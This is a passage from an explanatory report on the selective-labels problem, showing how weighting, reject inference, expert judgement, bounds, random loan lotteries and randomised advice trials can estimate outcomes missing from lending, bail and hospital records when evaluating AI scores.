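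Differences between judges can also suggest how borderline cases would turn out. In the invented example, the lenient judge released 200 more people than the strict one and had 27 more failures to return. If the lenient judge released everyone the strict judge would have released, plus 200 borderline defendants, then the failure rate among those 200 is 13.5%. This estimate can be wrong if the judges also differ in skill.

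*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which each judge hears the cases of 600 negligent people and 400 diligent ones. One judge finds 95% of the negligent people liable and 5% of the diligent ones. Another finds 55% and 45% liable. The first judge finds more people liable overall (590 against 510), but far fewer of the diligent ones. The same numbers could describe two loan officers, with a finding of liability standing for a loan and the negligent people for the good risks. The first officer makes 80 more loans than the second and gets 240 more repayments, which would imply that 300% of borderline applicants repay. That figure is obviously impossible, but a smaller difference in skill could produce a wrong answer that looked reasonable.

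Inconsistent decisions can be useful even without comparing judges. In the model in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, random noise in human decisions helps an algorithm unlearn the bias in them, presumably because people then sometimes choose a candidate they would normally pass over. Removing the bias completely requires extreme conditions, so an algorithm is more likely to reduce it.

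### Letting one borrower stand for several applicants

Inverse probability weighting weights each observed outcome so that it also represents similar cases whose outcomes nobody saw. The weight is 1 divided by the chance that the case was acted on. Suppose the officer with 1,000 applicants approves all 400 high scorers, of whom 340 repay, and a random tenth of the 600 low scorers. Of those 60 low scorers, 30 repay.

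- High scorers: 340 repayments × 1 = 340
- Low scorers: 30 repayments × 10 = 300
- Estimated base rate: (340 + 300) / 1,000 = 64%

That is the true base rate. The hit rate across all 460 loans is 80%.

In ordinary records, nobody has set the chance of a loan, so an analyst has to estimate it from the recorded facts. Weighting by that estimate assumes that, among applicants with the same recorded facts, who got a loan had nothing to do with who would repay. Suppose officers break this assumption by choosing the 60 low scorers after phoning their employers, and 57 repay. The analyst sees that one low scorer in ten got a loan, multiplies 57 by 10 and estimates a base rate of 91%. The plain hit rate was 86%, so weighting has made the estimate worse.

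Weighting also assumes that every kind of applicant had some chance of a loan. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this is rarely reasonable under selective labels, because the cases that experts find easiest to turn down never enter the record. Their weight would be 1 divided by zero. Even a chance of one in 500 is a problem, because a single borrower then stands for 500 people.

Credit analysts call attempts to estimate the missing outcomes "reject inference". In a simple version, the analyst fits a model to the approved loans, uses it to predict how the rejected applicants would have repaid, adds those predictions to the data, and fits the model again. This assumes that the pattern among approved applicants also holds for those below the approval cut-off.

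The earlier example of an AI that underestimated low scorers shows how this can fail. Approved applicants with scores of 90% and 70% repaid at those rates. An analyst who extends the pattern to the three rejected bands would estimate repayment rates of 50%, 30% and 10%, or 180 repayments in total. In fact, 340 of those applicants would have repaid. With the estimates filled in, the record of all 1,000 applicants looks complete and makes the AI's scores appear accurate, even though they were too low for the rejected applicants.

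Some lenders instead assume that rejected applicants default more often than approved ones with the same score, by a factor the analyst chooses. That allows for what the officer knew, but the factor is a guess. Among the 200 applicants with a 90% score in the phone-call example, those the officer refused would have defaulted nine times as often as those the officer approved, and few analysts would have picked nine. A credit bureau can help by showing how refused applicants repaid other lenders. But those loans had different terms, and outcomes are still missing for people every lender refused.

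### Using experts' judgement as the outcome

De-Arteaga and her colleagues propose treating experts' agreement as the outcome when experts always turn down a certain kind of case. To try this on the child-protection hotline data, they trained a model to predict whether a worker would screen a call in. If the predicted chance was below 5%, they recorded the call as one that would not have led to a placement outside the home. They could then use weighting to handle the less clear-cut calls.

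On the real data, this made no difference to overall performance, probably because the model could be that confident about only a few of the screened-out calls. The researchers then altered the data so that workers confidently and correctly screened out many more calls. A model trained only on the observed outcomes did badly on those calls, and adding the filled-in outcomes corrected this. But the researchers had built the workers' correctness into the altered data, so the test can't show how far to trust real experts when they agree.

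The method does in software what people do in memory according to the constructivist coding account, and it can preserve the same errors. Suppose every loan officer refuses applicants from one district, although 150 out of 200 would repay. The method records all 200 as defaults. An AI trained on these records gives applicants from the district very low scores, and the scores look accurate when checked against the same records. De-Arteaga and her colleagues left the problem of shared misconceptions to future work. They also describe a use that doesn't require trusting the experts. A bank can compare a model of outcomes with a model of the experts' decisions. If the two disagree about cases that experts confidently turn down, at least one of the two is wrong, and the bank knows which cases to investigate.

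Experts can also estimate missing outcomes one case at a time. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* concerns 2,497 cardiac arrest patients. For 1,429 of them, doctors had limited treatment or another fatal condition had intervened, so nobody could see whether they would have recovered. Three to five experts read a summary of each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

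The researchers did not count these estimates as true outcomes. They measured each model's accuracy on the patients with known outcomes, and separately measured its agreement with the experts on the others. Some models ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well but gave the other patients very different chances of recovery. These models would have seemed interchangeable to someone who looked only at the known outcomes. Agreement with the experts doesn't establish which model is right, though, because the experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to limit treatment.

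Sometimes a later event can stand in for the missing outcome. Schubert and colleagues used cardiac events within 30 days in this way. They also trained separate models on different forms of heart disease, using only patients who had had the invasive test, and then tried these models on untested patients at another hospital. The model trained on unstable angina, which may leave no trace on an ECG, scored 0.310, meaning that in more than two thirds of comparisons it ranked a patient who went on to have a cardiac event below one who didn't. Data from tested patients alone could not have revealed this. This check depends on the later event tracking the disease, which it does only roughly, because some missed cases cause no event within 30 days and some events have other causes.

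### Accepting a range

Some researchers prefer to work out what holds for every possible set of missing outcomes. This gives a range, which is sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose a bank approved 80 of 100 applicants who look the same in its records, and 60 of those 80 defaulted. If the bank had approved all 100, between 60 and 80 would have defaulted, depending on the 20 it refused. Even at the low end, refusing all 100 would produce fewer mistakes than approving them all.

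Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend this reasoning to regulators' questions about accuracy and fairness. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness by how similar the approval rates of two groups are. Their method tests whether an existing yes-or-no algorithm could be among the best possible compromises between accuracy and fairness. If no possible set of missing outcomes would place it among them, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and at least as fair, whatever the missing outcomes were.

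To get an exact answer instead of a range, they need the same two assumptions as weighting. They warn that accuracy figures calculated from observed outcomes may mislead regulators. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but a system's documentation could leave out the people whose outcomes matter most, such as defendants who were denied bail and would not have reoffended.

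A bank can also use ranges to train a model. In a method by Valdrighi and colleagues, the bank estimates the lowest and highest plausible chance that each rejected applicant would have repaid, then trains the model to do well in the worst case within those limits. They prove a limit on how much one round of this training can differ from training on everyone's outcomes. The limit shrinks as the bank rejects fewer people or narrows the ranges. In a lending simulation, the results came close to those of a bank that saw every outcome.

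A range from 0% to 100% is always correct but teaches the model little. A narrower range helps only if it contains the true rate. In the earlier example, the bank might have said that applicants with a 30% score would repay between 20% and 45% of the time. The true rate was 60%, so the guarantee would not have applied, and the bank could not have discovered this from its records.

### Lending to some rejected applicants at random

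If software uses a lottery to choose which rejected applicants get loans, the bank knows each one's chance of a loan because it set that chance, so it doesn't have to infer the loan officer's reasoning.

The officer who phoned employers refused 50 of the 200 applicants with a 90% score. Of the 150 approved, 135 repaid, so the score looked perfectly accurate in the records. If the software then approves ten of the 50 at random, one of them repays on average. Each of the ten represents five refused applicants, so the bank estimates that five of the 50 were good risks. Adding the 135 approved borrowers who repaid gives 140 out of 200, or 70%, which is the true rate. The officer's private information no longer distorts the result, because the ten were chosen at random. But if the officer could cancel the random loans that looked worst, the bank would again not know each refused applicant's chance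 of getting a loan.

Corbin and colleagues simulated a lottery of this kind in hospitals. They trained three models to predict whether a blood test would be abnormal. The tests measured hematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells), troponin I (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) and sodium. When a doctor ordered a test whose result the model could predict confidently, an alert would suggest cancelling it. If doctors followed the alerts, the easy cases would disappear from the record and the model would seem to get worse.

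The researchers used 10,000 past orders for each test, so they knew every result and could hide the ones that alerts would have prevented. They withheld 5% of the alerts at random. In those cases the test went ahead, and the researchers counted its result 20 times.

Without weighting, the estimate of how well the models ranked abnormal results above normal ones was up to 20% below the true value. Weighting recovered the true value at every alert threshold tested. It still worked with withheld shares from 99% down to 1%, but the estimates became less precise as the share shrank, because each result in that share counted for more, reaching 100 times at 1%.

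Real doctors would ignore some alerts and order the test anyway. Corbin and his colleagues treat the results of those tests as missing, because a doctor may insist on a test when the patient looks ill in a way the record doesn't show. This discards data but keeps the selection chances known. No doctors took part in the simulation, so it shows that the arithmetic works but not whether a hospital could run the scheme as planned.

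An audit also has to include the cases that seem too obvious to check. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) examines software that labels administrative texts to estimate a total in dollars. In one design, the software keeps its own label where it is confident and sends a sample of the remaining texts to human readers. The stated margin of error covers only the remaining texts. In 3 of 30 trials at the looser error limit, the software kept its own label for every text, so the stated margin of error was zero even though the labels could still be wrong.

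### What a 2% lottery costs and reveals

Suppose a bank gets 10,000 applications a year with the same mix of scores as in the first example. It approves 4,000 and rejects 6,000. A repaid loan earns $100 and a default loses $300, so lending pays only when more than 75% of borrowers repay. The bank then approves 2% of the rejected applicants at random, or 120 people. If the scores are correct, this is what it can expect (the margins of error are for 95% confidence):

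| Score | Rejected | Random loans | Repaid | Margin of error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2,000 | 40 | 28 | ±14 points | $800 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 40 | 20 | ±15 points | $4,000 |
| 30% | 2,000 | 40 | 12 | ±14 points | $7,200 |
| **All** | 6,000 | 120 | 60 | ±9 points | $12,000 |

The bank's ordinary loans earn $160,000, so the lottery costs 7.5% of its profit. Before the lottery, the base rate could have been anywhere from 34% to 94%. Afterwards, the bank can estimate that it is between about 59% and 69%.

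A year of random loans would also be enough to reveal a large error in the scores. If applicants with a 30% score actually repaid 60% of the time, about 24 of the 40 loans would be repaid instead of 12, a difference very unlikely to be due to luck. An error of 10 points would be much harder to detect. To measure the repayment rate at a score of 50% to within 5 points, the bank would need about 384 loans at that score, almost ten years' worth.

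The chance of a loan doesn't have to be the same for everyone, as long as it is above zero and the bank records it. A bank that cared mostly about where to set its cut-off could make all 120 random loans at a score of 70%. This would cost $2,400 and give a margin of error of about 8 points. If those applicants repaid 80% of the time, lending to all 2,000 would earn $40,000 a year. But the bank would learn nothing about the lower scores, which may be where the AI is most wrong.

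### Who bears the cost

The $12,000 is only the bank's share. Sixty people would default, as the bank had expected many of them to, and might face debt collectors and a damaged credit history. The other 60 would get loans that they could repay and would otherwise have been refused. A lender could reduce the harm by making smaller loans or by forgiving the debt of borrowers who were approved by the lottery and defaulted. But borrowers who knew their debt would be forgiven might repay less often, and the lottery would no longer measure ordinary repayment.

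The laboratory scheme places little burden on patients, because when the software withholds an alert, the patient has a blood test that a doctor had already ordered. A random biopsy is harder to defend, because it exposes a man with a low score to pain and possible infection for the sake of other patients. Doctors could offer random biopsies in a trial, but the men who consent may differ from those who don't.

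Random decisions are even harder to justify for bail. If a court released dangerous defendants by lottery, they could harm strangers who had no say in the matter. In some places, the law would also forbid it, as with the New Hampshire murder defendants. Hospitals could not choose at random which comatose patients to withdraw life support from. Continuing treatment at random would reveal some recoveries, but it might go against the wishes of patients and their families. In these settings, expert estimates and ranges may be the only acceptable substitutes, even though they are weaker evidence.

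Refusing to explore also does harm, but to different people. The 3,000 rejected applicants a year who would have repaid get nothing from the bank's caution, and they don't appear in its accounts.

### Randomising the advice instead of the decision

A court that can't randomise releases can still randomise whether the judge sees the AI's recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is enough to measure whether the advice reduces mistakes, even though some outcomes are still missing.

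For example, suppose a bank randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to loan officers with an AI and another 1,000 to officers without one. The officers without the AI approve 400 people, of whom 340 repay and 60 default. Those with it approve 450, of whom 390 repay and 60 default. Nobody knows how many applicants in each group would repay a loan, but because of the random assignment, this number, *G*, should be about the same in both. The officers without the AI wrongly refused *G* − 340 people, and those with it wrongly refused *G* − 390. *G* cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, and the defaults are equal, so the AI prevented about 50 mistakes.

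Ben-Michael and his colleagues ran such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly selected hearings, the judge saw a risk assessment, based on the defendant's age and criminal history, that recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge agreed with the recommendation about 70% of the time without seeing it, and about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it. The judge's error rate did not change.

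The same data can be used to estimate how an algorithm would perform if it decided alone, but only as a range. D'Amour explains that the uncertainty comes from the cases that people turned down and the algorithm would have accepted. Dane County had few such cases. In 9.4% of the hearings where the judge didn't see the assessment, the judge imposed cash bail and the assessment recommended release. In another 20.7%, the assessment recommended cash bail and the judge released the defendant, so the outcome was observed. The researchers could therefore conclude that the assessment alone would have made more mistakes than the judge about who would miss court or commit a violent crime, mainly by requiring bail from people who would have done neither. The range would be much wider at a bank whose AI would have approved many people the loan officers refused.

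The design assumes that the advice affects the outcome only through the decision. This assumption would fail if a judge told defendants that a computer had rated them high-risk and this changed how they behaved. The comparison could also be biased if the judge learned from the assessments and used that knowledge in hearings without them. A trial of advice measures whether people decide better with an AI, so it doesn't establish whether the outcome occurs in 30% of the cases scored at 30%.

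### What the user should see

Even a good estimate helps a loan officer only if it changes what the officer believes. The bank could show the officer a corrected calibration curve, the number of applicants with no known outcome, or the results of the loans made at random.

A corrected curve is the most direct answer to the officer's question. It should show a margin of error at each score and a gap where the bank has no outcomes, because a smooth line across the rejected scores would hide that this part of the curve is a guess. But people may not use a curve well. A graph didn't correct the overconfidence of Sieck and Arkes's participants, and participants in a study by Li, Yang and their colleagues rejected more good advice after learning that an AI was miscalibrated.

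The number of missing outcomes is easy to show and requires no assumptions, but a similar count didn't make Barron and his colleagues' participants any less naive. An officer can learn from a count that 6,000 people are missing, but not whether they were good risks.

Random loans provide outcomes that are missing from the count. Seeing these outcomes could correct both an officer who ignores the rejected applicants and one who assumes they would all have defaulted. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to correct an AI's overconfidence just by seeing outcomes, which gives some reason to think sampled outcomes would teach people more than a warning would.

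How the bank presents those results matters, however. If it added the 120 random loans to its dashboard of 4,000 ordinary ones, the overall repayment rate would drop from 85% to 84%, when the true rate for all applicants is 64%. The bank has to show the random loans separately or count each one 50 times. Showing a few individual cases could also mislead. If half of the refused applicants would repay, an officer who saw five of them would have a 19% chance of seeing at least four repay, and the same chance of seeing at least four default. A line such as "of 40 refused applicants with a 70% score who got a loan by lottery, 28 repaid" gives the result, the sample size and how the bank chose the sample.

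These suggestions are inferences from experiments on other displays. Corbin and his colleagues tested whether weighting recovers a model's true performance, but not whether doctors would trust the model more appropriately if they saw the corrected figure. De-Arteaga and her colleagues suggest that users may trust a model more if it agrees with them about cases they feel sure of, but they left testing this to future work. If so, a model that had learned the officers' shared mistakes would also win their trust.
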